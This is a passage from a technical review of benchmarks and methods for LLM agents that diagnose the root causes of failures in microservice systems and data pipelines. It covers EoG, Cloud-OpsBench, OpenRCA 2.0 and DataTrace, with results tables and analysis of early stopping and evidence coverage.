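The paper's headline result is a sevenfold gain in Majority@3, averaged across four models. The gains range from about 14-fold for GPT-OSS-120B and 10-fold for GPT-5.1 to 3-fold for Kimi K2 and 1.2-fold for Gemini 3 Flash.

Gemini 3 Flash did well without EoG. In the ordinary loop, it found the origin in at least two of three runs for 26 of the 35 incidents, though it was right in all three runs for only 51% of incidents. With EoG, it found the origin in at least two runs for 33 incidents. This gain would be statistically significant at the 5% level only if EoG failed on at most one incident that the loop had solved.

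Gemini's loop also read far more than the others, with 23 times as many input tokens as GPT-OSS-120B's. Among the four loop agents, those that read more had higher Majority@3 scores. We would expect this if the weaker agents were stopping early, but a comparison of four models that differ in many other ways can't establish that they were.

With three of the models, EoG used 2.4 to 7.6 times as many input tokens as the loop, so extra computation might explain part of its advantage. It cannot explain most of the advantage with GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2. Three loop runs with either model used more input tokens than one EoG run, yet the best of the three, picked with hindsight, scored far below what EoG achieved in most of its runs. With GPT-OSS-120B, three loop runs used less than half as many input tokens as one EoG run, so it remains unclear how much of the advantage came from extra computation.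 The token counts also exclude hidden reasoning, which may be a large part of the total.

Jha and colleagues stress that EoG narrows the gap between Pass@3 and Majority@3. Reliability matters in this work because an engineer cannot safely try out three diagnoses on a live system. But the narrower gap is largely a consequence of higher accuracy. The gap is the share of incidents that an agent solves exactly once in three attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, that share is

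$$3p(1-p)^2,$$

which peaks at 44% when $p$ is one third and falls to 3% when $p$ is 0.9. Any system that is right nine times out of ten will have a small gap.

### The algorithm as a prompt, and the controller without messages

Two ablations, tests that remove part of a system, help show where the gains came from. In one, the researchers gave the loop agent the EoG algorithm as written instructions, with no program to carry it out. In the other, they kept the controller and removed the messages. The table converts the reported Majority@3 recall into incidents out of 35. A dash means no result.

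| Model | Ordinary loop | Loop with EoG as a prompt | Controller without messages | Full EoG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 1 | 29 | 31 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2 | – | 26 | 31 |
| Kimi K2 | 10 | 0 | 27 | 31 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26 | 0 | 30 | 33 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | – | – | 14 | 23 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | – | – | 21 | 27 |
| Mistral Large | – | – | 25 | 28 |

The algorithm failed when given to the model as a prompt, with Majority@3 recall of 2.9% for GPT-5.1 and zero for Kimi K2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Jha and colleagues conclude that maintaining the list, labels and messages in context while also working out the cause was too much for the model. This result goes further than Kim and colleagues' experiment on OpenRCA because the prompt described a complete search procedure.

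Gemini's zero is suspicious, however. Its Pass@3 recall was 71.4%, which means it solved 25 incidents in exactly one of the three runs and none in two or more. If the runs were independent, the chance of solving an incident exactly once could be at most 44%, and a model at that limit would also solve 26% of incidents at least twice. Three comparable runs would almost never produce both 71% and zero. A technical problem may have affected some of the runs, for instance by leaving them without a valid answer. The figures for GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 could easily arise by chance from a low success rate. We can therefore safely conclude that instructions did not reproduce EoG's reliability, but not that they reduced Gemini's count from 26 incidents to none.

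The controller without messages produced most of the improvement. Across the four models that also ran in the ordinary loop, full EoG gained 84 incidents, 70 of them from the controller alone. Messages added between two and nine incidents per model, with the largest gain for GPT-OSS-20B, the weakest. Messages both correct labels and trigger further visits, so their contribution includes the effects of revised labels and a wider search.

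Even without messages, EoG differs from the loop agent in its fixed route, small packets, strict definition of an origin and initial ranking of suspicious changes. Access to data does not explain the difference in results, because the loop agent could call the same tool that builds the packets. The initial ranking might explain it, because if a configuration change caused the incident, the ranking could put the origin at the top of the list and leave little to search for. A controller that visited components in random order from the same starting list would show how much the graph contributes.

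That test is worth running because a system can contain a graph and owe its accuracy to something else, as research on another kind of diagnosis system suggests. In *Does Graph Structure Earn Its Place in Microservice Root-Cause Analysis?*, Buljić (2026) trained models on RCAEval that differed only in one term, which added information from neighbors in the graph. On incidents like those in training, the graph model scored 0.003 higher than the conventional model on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference well within chance. These were not language models, and they did not choose what to examine.

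### How ITBench runs end

In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) labelled 310 runs of the Codex-based loop agent using MAST, a catalogue of 14 failure types that the Berkeley team had derived from seven multi-agent frameworks. Failed runs averaged 2.6 failure types with Gemini 3 Flash, 4.7 with Kimi K2 and 5.3 with GPT-OSS-120B.

Kimi K2 had the most trouble with stopping. The researchers say it often quit just before solving the problem or looped indefinitely, and they report increases of 46% for premature termination and 43% for being unaware of the termination conditions. These increases appear to be percentage-point differences between failed and successful runs, because the same article gives an increase of 52% for faulty verification with Gemini, and Jha and colleagues found that fault in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful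 ones. If so, Kimi K2 stopped prematurely in at least 46% of its failed runs. A rule requiring more steps might help some of those runs succeed, but it would prolong runs that were already looping.

Faulty verification means that the agent checked its answer badly and declared it correct. It was common in all three models:

| Model | Failed runs with faulty verification | Successful runs with faulty verification |
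|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Sebin and colleagues call this the strongest predictor of failure across the models. That fits Gemini, which often found the right signals and ended the run before cross-checking them. For Kimi K2, however, the difference between failed and successful runs is 40 points, compared with 46 for premature termination. The label may also be partly circular, because someone who knows a diagnosis was wrong has good reason to judge its verification faulty.

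Repeated steps were a poor sign of failure. They appeared in 71% of Gemini's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones, and Sebin and colleagues suggest that Gemini sometimes failed because it did not recheck the evidence enough. Longer runs would not fix Kimi K2's problem. In 92% of its failures, its actions did not match its reasoning. For example, it identified the right next step and then ran a redundant command. In about a quarter of its failures, it stopped investigating the incident to debug its own scripts.

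In an appendix, Jha and colleagues attribute 6.2% of the failures in their own runs to premature termination, but that figure almost certainly comes from the original MAST study of other agents, not from ITBench. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, lists the same percentages, to the decimal, for the MAST study. The same mistake undermines the paper's claim that EoG eliminates the categories behind over two-thirds of observed failures.

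In an earlier account of this analysis, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) recommend that a program, rather than the model, decide when a task is finished, using objective evidence. EoG follows half of this advice, since its controller ends the search but relies on labels that the model assigned.

### What EoG needs, and how far to trust the comparison

EoG needs a usable dependency graph before an incident begins. Commercial monitoring products, including IBM's own Instana, build such graphs automatically. The graph can have gaps, as in the flash sale, as long as the missing neighbor appears in a log or trace. The system also needs a record of configuration changes and a tool that gathers the relevant data about a component without burying it in irrelevant data. Jha and colleagues advise domain experts to add specialized filters to this tool, which takes work for each new kind of system. Removing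 traces made no statistically significant difference, probably because logs, metrics and events held the same clues.

An agent can also miss the origin when a program controls its route. In one incident that Bi and colleagues describe, a shop's cart service could not connect to its inventory service, which logged no errors and stopped receiving requests. mABC, whose program follows the calls from the alert, compared only services that still received calls and stopped at the cart. A single agent that ran in a loop and wrote its own database queries found 1,291 log lines about refused connections to the inventory service. It then confirmed that requests to the inventory service had fallen to zero and named that service as the cause. EoG would probably avoid mABC's mistake, because its model would read the cart's logs and could suggest the inventory service, but Bi and colleagues did not test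 EoG.

Their comparison included five ITBench incidents, on which the loop agent with database queries was right 84% of the time and Codex 80%. Five published diagnosis agents with more prescribed procedures ranged from 0% to 67%. Five incidents are very few, but these results and Gemini 3 Flash's suggest that a capable model in an ordinary loop can do well on this kind of task, so newer models may not need such a controller.

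Independent evidence on EoG is lacking. Jha was the lead author of ITBench, and the IBM team behind EoG also built the loop agent it was compared with. Jha and colleagues report that their loop agent outperforms earlier published ones on ITBench, which is some evidence that it was not a weak baseline. But it evidently suited some models badly, since it did not run at all with GPT-OSS-20B, MiniMax M2.1 or Mistral Large because of failures in Codex.

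*PRAXIS* (Cui, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results. Its model moves through a graph of services and then a graph of each service's code, labelling each service a primary failure, a symptom or unrelated. In one incident, the only alert was for a slow recommendation service, which logged no errors. The service's code showed that it kept retrying when an external database failed to respond, so the search moved on to that database and found a storage failure. Across 30 incidents, PRAXIS identified the root cause 73.9% of the time, 3.4 times the rate of a loop agent, and used 166,500 tokens per successful diagnosis, compared with 884,900 for the loop. The paper extends the evidence to faults in code, but it is not an independent check because Jha is also an author.

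Loop agents still have much room to improve under stricter scoring. ITBench-AA, from IBM and the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, uses 59 incidents. A run scores zero if it misses any true cause; otherwise, its score is its precision. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47% in May 2026, and Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* now lists GPT-5.6 Sol first, with 56.2%. These scores are not comparable with the F1 figures for EoG.

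Longer investigations did not produce better scores in the May results. GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%. Artificial Analysis and IBM found that models that investigated too much tended to include symptoms that occurred at the same time in their answers. Some also went past the accepted origin and blamed the tool the testers had used to inject the fault. That tool did start the failure, but the answer key stops one step short of it, so an agent that traces the failure all the way back loses points for its last step.

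## Cloud-OpsBench: correct diagnoses with incomplete evidence

ITBench scores only the final answer. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also scores the evidence that each agent collects. In a plain tool-use loop, GPT-5 correctly diagnosed 68% of incidents, but in nearly half of those it had not seen all the evidence needed to justify its answer.

The benchmark appeared in March 2026 with 452 incidents. A November revision expanded it to 754 incidents, covering 57 fault types, and replaced the method for scoring investigations.

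### Recording an incident

The same fault can have different effects each time someone injects it into a live system. A half-second network delay may cause a cascade of timeouts in one run and only a harmless retry in the next. This makes it hard to compare two agents fairly.

Wang and colleagues therefore injected each fault once into a running Kubernetes system, confirmed that it caused the expected trouble and saved a snapshot. A program built the snapshot by running the diagnostic commands an agent might plausibly try and storing their outputs, about 487 per incident in the first version. When an agent issues one of these commands, it gets the stored output. If it asks about a component that does not exist, it gets a realistic error. Every agent can access the same evidence but still has to decide what to look at. The benchmark leaves out faults that require a long history to diagnose.

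The incidents come from Online Boutique, a demonstration shop from Google, and from TrainTicket, the booking application that Zhang and colleagues also used. A correct diagnosis must name both the faulty component and the type of fault.

### Scoring evidence without a fixed sequence

The first version of Cloud-OpsBench compared an agent's commands with those on an expert's path, so an agent that learned the same fact through a different command lost credit. The revised version uses an evidence graph for each incident to score agents on the facts they learn instead.

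In one incident, a Kubernetes service has a selector that matches no pods. A selector is a list of labels, and the service sends requests only to pods that carry all of them. The addresses of those pods are the service's endpoints. The currency service's selector requires two labels, `app=currencyservice` and `env=production`, but the pods lack the second one, so the service has no endpoints and requests to it fail.

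The graph contains four facts, which Wang and colleagues call milestones:

- $M_1$: the service has no endpoints.
- $M_2$: the selector requires both labels.
- $M_3$: the pods lack `env=production`.
- $M_4$: the application's configuration file shows both the selector and the pods' labels.

The evidence is complete when the agent has established

$$M_1 \wedge [M_4 \vee (M_2 \wedge M_3)],$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". The agent must find the symptom, and then either read the configuration file or look up the selector and the labels separately. It can establish most of these facts in several ways. A description of the service reveals the selector, for example, and so does a detailed listing.

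An agent also gets partial credit for evidence coverage, the share of the necessary observations that it actually made. An "and" takes the average of its parts, and an "or" takes the best of its alternatives. An agent that sees the missing endpoints and the selector, but never looks at the pods' labels, scores

$$\frac{1 + \max\left(0, \frac{1+0}{2}\right)}{2} = 0.75.$$

Extra commands don't reduce this score. A separate score measures whether the agent established facts in a sensible order, such as finding the symptom before investigating the configuration.

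Each graph contains three milestones on average, with about three ways to establish each milestone. Two experienced practitioners reviewed every graph, and a third settled disagreements. The review led to changes in 9.4% of the graphs. A milestone counts as established when the relevant fact appears in a tool result, whether or not the model uses it.

### Eleven models in the same loop

All eleven models ran in the same ReAct loop, with a limit of 20 steps. The table gives the percentage of incidents with a correct diagnosis and the percentage with complete evidence.

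| Model | Boutique: correct | Boutique: complete | TrainTicket: correct | TrainTicket: complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 78 | 65 | 53 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73 | 57 | 63 | 51 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 72 | 64 | 56 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 68 | 39 | 68 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67 | 62 | 58 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66 | 64 | 62 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63 | 56 | 42 | 23 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 59 | 44 | 64 | 41 |
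| Qwen3-14B | 42 | 55 | 25 | 39 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 34 | 26 | 33 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21 | 19 | 26 | 26 |

Mean accuracy was 59% on Online Boutique and 49% on TrainTicket. GLM-5.1 had the best result on Online Boutique, at 78%, and GPT-5 had the best on TrainTicket, at 68%. The 15% complete-evidence figure for Claude Sonnet 4 on TrainTicket is probably a misprint, because the paper's breakdown by difficulty implies about 46%.

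The number of steps an agent takes is a poor guide to whether it has gathered all the evidence. Qwen3-8B took almost 16 steps per incident on Online Boutique, but 45% of its tool calls repeated earlier ones, and it gathered all the evidence in only 19% of incidents. GPT-5 took fewer than six steps and almost never repeated a call. Most of its calls produced relevant evidence, but it often stopped with one or two facts missing.

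The program around the model also affects how soon the model stops. In the March version, which used a different agent framework, Claude Sonnet 4 answered without any valid tool calls in 32% of runs and averaged about four calls. In the revised version, it averaged more than nine steps on Online Boutique. The incidents and scoring also changed, so the framework may not account for the whole difference.

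### Early and wrong, early and right, complete and wrong

For three of the models, the published figures are detailed enough to calculate how often correct diagnoses came with complete evidence. The table gives percentages of incidents.

| Model and system | Right, complete | Right, incomplete | Wrong, incomplete | Wrong, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Boutique | 35 | 33 | 28 | 4 |
| GPT-5, TrainTicket | 39 | 29 | 30 | 2 |
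| Qwen3.5-27B, Boutique | 56 | 16 | 20 | 8 |
| Qwen3-14B, Boutique | 33 | 9 | 36 | 22 |
| Qwen3-14B, TrainTicket | 21 | 4 | 57 | 18 |

GPT-5 rarely gave a wrong diagnosis once it had all the evidence. Its problem was stopping before then, though it was still right in about half of the incidents where it stopped early. Those correct early diagnoses accounted for 33.1% of all incidents on Online Boutique and 29.4% on TrainTicket.

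Qwen3-14B often gave a wrong diagnosis even after collecting all the evidence it needed. On TrainTicket, it did so in nearly half of such runs. Many of its runs with incomplete evidence were not early stops, since it averaged more than 14 steps and repeated over a quarter of its calls.

Wang and colleagues read a selection of wrong diagnoses and found that some agents anchored on prominent symptoms, such as 503 errors from the frontend, high latency or a processor alert. A 503 error means a service is unavailable, but the frontend may return one because a service behind it has failed. Other agents inspected one abnormal pod, formed a plausible explanation and stopped before checking alternatives.

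The same mistake is easy to make on TrainTicket, where many services share a database. When the database fails, the errors appear in the logs of the services that use it, and agents sometimes blamed those services. Qwen3.5-Plus identified the right type of fault in 79% of TrainTicket incidents but the right component in only 67%. Wang and colleagues chose the runs to illustrate different kinds of failure, so the runs don't show how common each kind is.

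Some of the wrong and incomplete runs reflect the difficulty of the incident more than haste. About a quarter of the TrainTicket incidents are performance faults in which the pods look healthy and the injected fault leaves no explicit trace. GPT-5 solved none of these, and they account for most of its wrong answers on that system. Qwen3.5-Plus collected all the necessary evidence in 38% of these incidents and solved 29%, so the evidence was available.

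An agent can collect every required fact and still reach the wrong diagnosis, because it gives some facts too little weight or confuses two similar faults, such as a wrong port and a wrong protocol in a health check. Further tool calls can also introduce misleading evidence. If an agent tests a connection on the wrong port, the connection fails, and the agent may treat this failure as part of the incident.

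In one incident on Online Boutique, the agent stopped early but made the correct diagnosis. It saw that the shipping service had no endpoints and that its selector was `app=shipping_service`, and concluded that the selector didn't match the pods' labels. The pods were labeled `app=shippingservice`, without the underscore, but the agent never checked the labels, so its coverage score was 0.75.

The inference was reasonable, because the underscore looks out of place next to the service's name. But a service can also lack endpoints because no healthy pod is running, and the pods might have used a third spelling. The agent could have checked both possibilities with a single command.

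In another case, the agent reached the correct diagnosis with less evidence. The product catalogue's latency had risen from about 2 milliseconds to 4,004, and the agent blamed an artificial delay in the code. It had checked the alerts, the pods' status, the error logs and the configuration, but it never opened the source code, which contained an instruction to sleep for three seconds. None of the evidence it had seen pointed specifically to the code, so its coverage score was one third.

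To check the scoring, Wang and colleagues reviewed 100 runs scored as correct but incomplete, drawn at random from three models. In 73, the agent had stopped at a revealing log entry or event without tracing it back to the configuration or resource that caused it. In 22, the evidence was ambiguous and the agent had guessed. In the other 5, the agent had established the cause by a valid route that the graph did not include. The scoring method therefore seems to be wrong about few of these runs, although the same people designed the method and reviewed the runs.

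### One model in five programs

The eleven-model comparison used a single program. In another experiment, the researchers ran one model, GLM-5.1, in five programs with the same diagnostic tools and a limit of 50 tool calls. Three are common designs: the ReAct loop, a planner that sets subgoals for a loop to investigate, and a "reflection" agent that checks its draft diagnosis against the evidence and can then investigate further. The other two, Codex and OpenCode, are coding agents.

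| System | Program | Correct (%) | Complete (%) | Tool calls | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boutique | ReAct loop | 81 | 68 | 7.4 | 55,000 |
| | Planner | 76 | 64 | 8.0 | 60,000 |
| | Reflection | 84 | 68 | 7.4 | 77,000 |
| | Codex | 86 | 83 | 11.9 | 126,000 |
| | OpenCode | 84 | 81 | 11.7 | 106,000 |
| TrainTicket | ReAct loop | 55 | 38 | 10.2 | 129,000 |
| | Planner | 62 | 50 | 9.9 | 127,000 |
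| | Reflection | 57 | 36 | 11.7 | 231,000 |
| | Codex | 67 | 81 | 16.9 | 205,000 |
| | OpenCode | 63 | 71 | 22.0 | 361,000 |

With the same model and tools, the share of TrainTicket investigations with complete evidence ranged from 36% to 81%, so early stopping is not a fixed property of GLM-5.1. The step limit did not cause it either, since the plain loop made about seven diagnostic calls per incident on Online Boutique whether the limit was 20 or 50.

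Reflection used more tokens but did not make the investigations more complete. A model that checks its draft against the evidence it already has may find that they agree and see no reason to look for what is missing. Codex and OpenCode made many more tool calls and completed far more investigations. The experiment does not show which feature of these programs was responsible, since they differ from the plain loop in their instructions, their handling of context and much else. Codex also ran the ITBench loop agent that found so few origins with GPT-5.1, so it does not always prevent early stopping.

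Accuracy improved much less than the completeness of the evidence. On TrainTicket, replacing the plain loop with Codex raised the share of complete investigations by 43 percentage points and the share of correct diagnoses by 12. Codex gathered complete evidence in 81% of incidents but diagnosed only 67% correctly, so in at least 14% it had complete evidence and still got the diagnosis wrong. As the agent gathers more evidence, misinterpretation accounts for a larger share of the remaining errors.

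Gathering more complete evidence also costs more because it takes more tokens. On Online Boutique, Codex used 2.3 times as many tokens as the plain loop and scored five points higher on accuracy. But using more tokens did not guarantee a better result. On TrainTicket, OpenCode used far more tokens than Codex and did worse on both measures.

### Learning from earlier incidents

Engineers rely heavily on past incidents, so Wang and colleagues tested whether agents could do the same. They set aside about half of the incidents for each root cause and collected GPT-5's successful runs on them. For each new incident, one method showed the agent three of these runs from incidents with similar symptoms. The other gave it a written procedure distilled from runs in the same category of fault.

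On Online Boutique, the example runs raised average accuracy across three models from 70% to 79%, and the rate of complete evidence from 62% to 75%. The written procedures raised these averages only to 71% and 64%, and made Qwen3.5-27B worse. On TrainTicket, the example runs raised the rate of complete evidence from 40% to 46% but reduced accuracy from 58% to 56%. Similar symptoms can have different causes, so a retrieved run may lead an agent to check the wrong things.

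The examples might have helped more if the researchers had chosen them differently. If "successful" meant only that the diagnosis was right, nearly half of GPT-5's example runs on Online Boutique stopped before the evidence was complete.

### OpenRCA 2.0 and the path from cause to symptom

Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRCA 2.0*, also looked for unsupported answers, but by testing whether an agent could connect the faulty service to the observed symptom. They constructed the correct paths from fault to symptom by working forward from the fault they had injected, checking how it affected one service after another. This is more reliable than reasoning backward from a symptom, which might have several causes.

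The benchmark has 500 incidents. According to *OpenRCA2 v1* (2026), the page that accompanies the published data, 314 come from TrainTicket, 132 from a hotel reservation system and 54 from a demonstration shop. The longest path in an incident covers 3.46 services on average and nine at most.

Across eleven models, agents named at least one faulty service in 76.0% of incidents but connected it to the symptom by a verified path in only 61.5%. About a fifth of the answers that named a faulty service therefore lacked a valid explanation. Agents named exactly the right set of faulty services in only 20.7% of incidents. That standard is much stricter because some incidents have several origins, such as one in which two services of the hotel system had faults at the same time.

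Lu and colleagues, from the same research group, found a similar weakness on RCABench. To measure how well each agent explained the spread of a fault, they compared the links between services in its explanation with the true ones and calculated an F1 score. Even among correct diagnoses, no system's average exceeded 0.67. Replacing Qwen with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in ThinkDepth.ai helped it find the origin more often but raised this score only from 0.66 to 0.67.

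These scores measure something different from what Cloud-OpsBench measures. An agent that copied a path from a dependency graph could earn full credit for the path, but not if it were scored against an evidence graph. The models Riddell and colleagues tested could also have taken this shortcut. An agent could also read all the right data and then describe the path badly. The 14.5-point gap therefore doesn't measure early stopping, although early stopping may contribute to it.

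*A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) includes a set of 400 incidents, with a combined score for the agent's answer and the key evidence in its reasoning. The stated purpose is to distinguish evidence-based reasoning from "keyword luck".

### Is a quick correct answer a fault?

GPT-5's short, correct runs might show skill like that of an experienced engineer who recognizes an error message and names the cause at once. In 73 of the 100 runs that Wang and colleagues reviewed, the agent had seen a log entry or event that pointed clearly to one type of fault, and they acknowledge that such clues often correlate strongly with the right answer. By design, their scoring also counts a diagnosis by elimination as incomplete, even if the reasoning is sound.

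Research on coding agents suggests that efficient shortcuts and lucky successes both occur. *AgentLens* (2026) examined 1,136 runs in which a coding agent's changes passed the tests. It classed 10.7% as "Lucky Passes", in which a weak process happened to produce a correct result, and distinguished them from runs that took an unusual but valid and efficient route. *DataTrace* (2026), which measures lucky guesses in data pipelines, reports that the lucky share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% depending on the model.

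Wang and colleagues defend their stricter standard by arguing that someone has to repair the system after the diagnosis, and a repair changes a particular setting. In another of their examples, an agent correctly found that a TrainTicket service was using an invalid database port, 34001, and confirmed that the connection failed. It never looked up the port the database actually offered, 3306, so an engineer would still have to find that number before making the repair. This is a good argument for complete evidence when a repair follows directly, but a weaker one when the diagnosis is only used to decide which team to alert.

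On TrainTicket, GPT-5 was right in about 96% of its complete runs and 49% of its incomplete ones. Much of this difference comes from the hard performance faults. Without them, the published breakdown suggests that the incomplete runs were right roughly 80% of the time. Diagnosing without all the evidence is therefore a useful shortcut, but it still fails far more often than a full investigation, though some of the remaining difference may come from harder incidents.

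The incidents in a benchmark may make shortcuts look more reliable than they are. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) examined older public datasets and found that in most cases the faulty service also showed the most prominent symptom. An agent that always blames the service with the most prominent symptom would do well on such data. It would fail when a fault with mild symptoms in one service causes more prominent errors in another, and a score based only on answers would not reveal this weakness until such an incident occurred.

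There is also some evidence that the skipped checks can change the answer. Lu and colleagues built a prototype that gives an agent an overview of the available data before it starts and prompts it to look for gaps before it answers. Accuracy rose by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points in all fourteen combinations of model, program and dataset they tested. On one dataset, the share of runs that claimed a link between two services without testing it fell from 57.3% to 44.7%, but misinterpretations of the data did not decline.

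A direct test of expertise would pair incidents that produce the same log entry from different causes. An agent that relied only on the entry would give both incidents the same diagnosis and get one wrong. An expert would recognize when the entry was ambiguous and make the extra check. Recorded snapshots would make these pairs practical to build because researchers could keep everything else the agent sees nearly the same.

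## DataTrace: distant faults in data pipelines and training on evidence

On Cloud-OpsBench, GPT-5 often answered quickly and correctly because it had seen a revealing log entry. A data pipeline can fail without producing one. It copies raw records into a database, cleans and combines them in stages, and builds the tables behind a company's reports. If one stage uses yesterday's data, every later stage still runs, and the only symptom is a wrong number in the final tables.

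In November 2026, Kwok, Lin and Luo published *DataTrace*, a benchmark that tests whether agents can find the origin of such faults and whether they inspect the evidence for their answers. They also trained a model to gather that evidence. The training results are relevant to a common explanation for early stopping, which is that developers reward agents only for their final answers.

### Injecting faults into 83 data environments

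The researchers assembled 83 working environments from public benchmarks, open-source projects, real user problems and pipelines they wrote themselves. A program turns each environment into a graph. The nodes include tables, columns, tests, logs and incident reports, and the links record which objects depend on which. The program then creates most of the tasks as follows:

1. It takes a working pipeline and applies one of 21 kinds of fault, such as renaming a column or deleting values.
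2. It runs the pipeline again and records the symptom, usually at a later stage.
3. It uses the graph to find the path between the symptom and the faulty object. This path becomes the answer key for the evidence.

The tasks need no hand labeling. The program keeps a task only if the symptom is reproducible, a solver given the answer can find the cause, and the evidence path is not trivial. In the core set, 448 of 544 tasks passed.

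An error message often names the object that failed, and sometimes the cause. When a figure is wrong but there is no error message, the agent has much less information and has to work back through the tables that feed the figure until it finds the one that is wrong.

### The exchange-rate case

In the paper's main example, a dashboard shows daily revenue of \$124 million instead of the expected \$127 million. No test fails. The figure comes from this chain:

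exchange rates → payments converted to dollars → revenue → dashboard

A date condition in the exchange-rate table is off by one day, so the table supplies the previous day's rates. The payments table converts foreign payments at those rates, the revenue table adds up the converted payments, and the dashboard displays the total. The fault is three stages upstream of the wrong total on the dashboard. Each later stage calculates correctly, so an agent could check the revenue table's code and find nothing wrong.

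The example also includes two decoys. One is a second view of the payments that only passes the data along. The other is an issue tracker report that blames the dashboard's query, so an agent that trusts it would stop at the symptom.

Two agents both correctly name the exchange-rate table. The first inspects the rates and the payments and traces the dependencies. The second reads only the dashboard figure and the log of the pipeline's last run, then guesses. To distinguish them, Kwok and colleagues calculate evidence coverage. If $V(T)$ is the set of objects inspected during run $T$ and $\pi^*$ is the accepted evidence path, then

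$$\mathrm{coverage}(T) = \frac{|V(T) \cap \pi^*|}{|\pi^*|}.$$

The accepted path contains the exchange rates, the payments and the revenue table. The first agent scores 1 and the second 1/3. A correct answer counts as a lucky guess if coverage is below one half:

$$\mathrm{LG}(T) = \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{v} = v^* \ \text{and}\ \mathrm{coverage}(T) < \tfrac{1}{2}\right].$$

Here $\hat{v}$ is the object the agent named, $v^*$ is the true origin, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

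The paper gives the second agent a score of 1/3, but the formula appears to give 0, because neither the dashboard figure nor the log is on the three-item path. The paper does not explain which item counted, though the agent's answer is a lucky guess under either score.

### Results for seven models

The main test uses 64 tasks from 13 environments, with two attempts per task. None of the scored runs included decoys. The table gives percentages for seven commercial models.

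| Model | Correct | Correct and supported | Unsupported share of correct answers | Mean coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69 | 59 | 15 | 82 |
| Kimi K3 | 64 | 53 | 17 | 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63 | 52 | 17 | 69 |
| GLM-5.2 | 49 | 40 | 19 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41 | 34 | 17 | 84 |
| Grok 4.5 | 31 | 23 | 23 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20 | 16 | 16 | 84 |

Mean accuracy was 48%, and on average 18% of a model's correct answers were unsupported. Stronger models solved more tasks, but their correct answers were not clearly better supported. (The wider range of 0.5% to 23.2% that *DataTrace* quotes for lucky successes is AgentLens's result for coding agents.)

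The coverage column suggests that early stopping was not the main problem for the weaker models. Gemini 3.5 Flash had slightly higher coverage than GPT-5.6 Sol but solved less than a third as many tasks. Gemini's mean coverage was 84%, so at most 32% of its runs could have covered less than half of the evidence path. About 80% of its runs gave no correct diagnosis, so at least about 48% failed even though the agent had inspected half or more of the path.

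The 18% figure depends on the cutoff. In a larger collection of 20,026 runs, raising the cutoff from 0.4 to 0.6 increased the share of correct answers classed as unsupported from 33% to 70%. The kinds of fault most prone to lucky guesses stayed much the same.

### Error messages, fault types and neglected evidence

All 75 unsupported correct answers were among the 326 correct answers the models gave on tasks with an explicit failure, such as an error or a failed test. The 105 correct answers on tasks with a silently wrong figure all met the coverage threshold, so silent faults did make successful agents follow the dependencies. Silent faults were also harder, with 36% of runs correct, compared with 54% for explicit failures.

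The next table shows the percentage of runs that were both correct and supported, by kind of fault.

| Fault | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate record identifiers | 100 | 85 | 23 | 0 |
| Tables joined on the wrong column | 96 | 92 | 77 | 50 |
| Date condition off by one | 100 | 100 | 92 | 8 |
| Uniqueness rule not enforced | 100 | 50 | 33 | 0 |
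| Values missing from source data | 15 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Column renamed | 8 | 8 | 12 | 15 |

The two faults at the bottom are difficult for different reasons. When someone renames a column, the next stage fails with an error that names the missing column, and an agent can answer from that message alone. In a pilot study, GPT-5 identified the cause of every such fault, but 92% of its runs were lucky guesses. With missing values, agents usually recognized the kind of fault but blamed the wrong object. Across a pooled set of runs, they chose the right kind 93% and the right object only 6% of the time.

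To see how much agents relied on error messages, the researchers withheld the detailed logs from GPT-5 mini and replaced the precise symptom with a general description. Lucky guesses fell from 15% of runs to none, and mean coverage rose from 0.81 to 0.90. But accuracy fell from 35% (seven of 20 runs) to 10% (two of 20). The error messages allowed the agent to skip part of the investigation, but they also helped it find the cause.

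Agents also rarely checked certain kinds of evidence. No model looked at a query plan, which shows how the database will carry out a query, in more than 12% of runs. In a separate test on realistic workspaces, GPT-5 opened the incident reports in only 3.5% of runs, and two smaller models never did. In one run, GPT-5 correctly identified the kind of fault but blamed the wrong table. It had not opened a report stating that "the link to account is not populated".

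Accuracy improved with a different prompt, which pointed out the incident reports and required the agent to trace toward the origin before answering. GPT-5 mini then read the reports in every run instead of none, and its accuracy rose from 46% to 71%. GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 0% to 14%. Because the prompt added both instructions at once, the experiment doesn't show which of the two helped. The prompt was more specific than the general warnings that failed on OpenRCA.

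Some runs failed even after the agent had read all the evidence. The researchers also built ten tasks from real user complaints, in which the complaint defined the correct output. GPT-5 inspected the whole evidence path in every run but named the wrong object in 30% of them. GPT-5 mini named the wrong object in 55% of its runs.

### How distance makes early stopping more likely

Simple arithmetic suggests why a distant origin should be harder to find. Suppose an agent continues at each link with probability $p$, regardless of what happened at earlier links. The chance that it completes $d$ links is

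$$P(d) = p^d.$$

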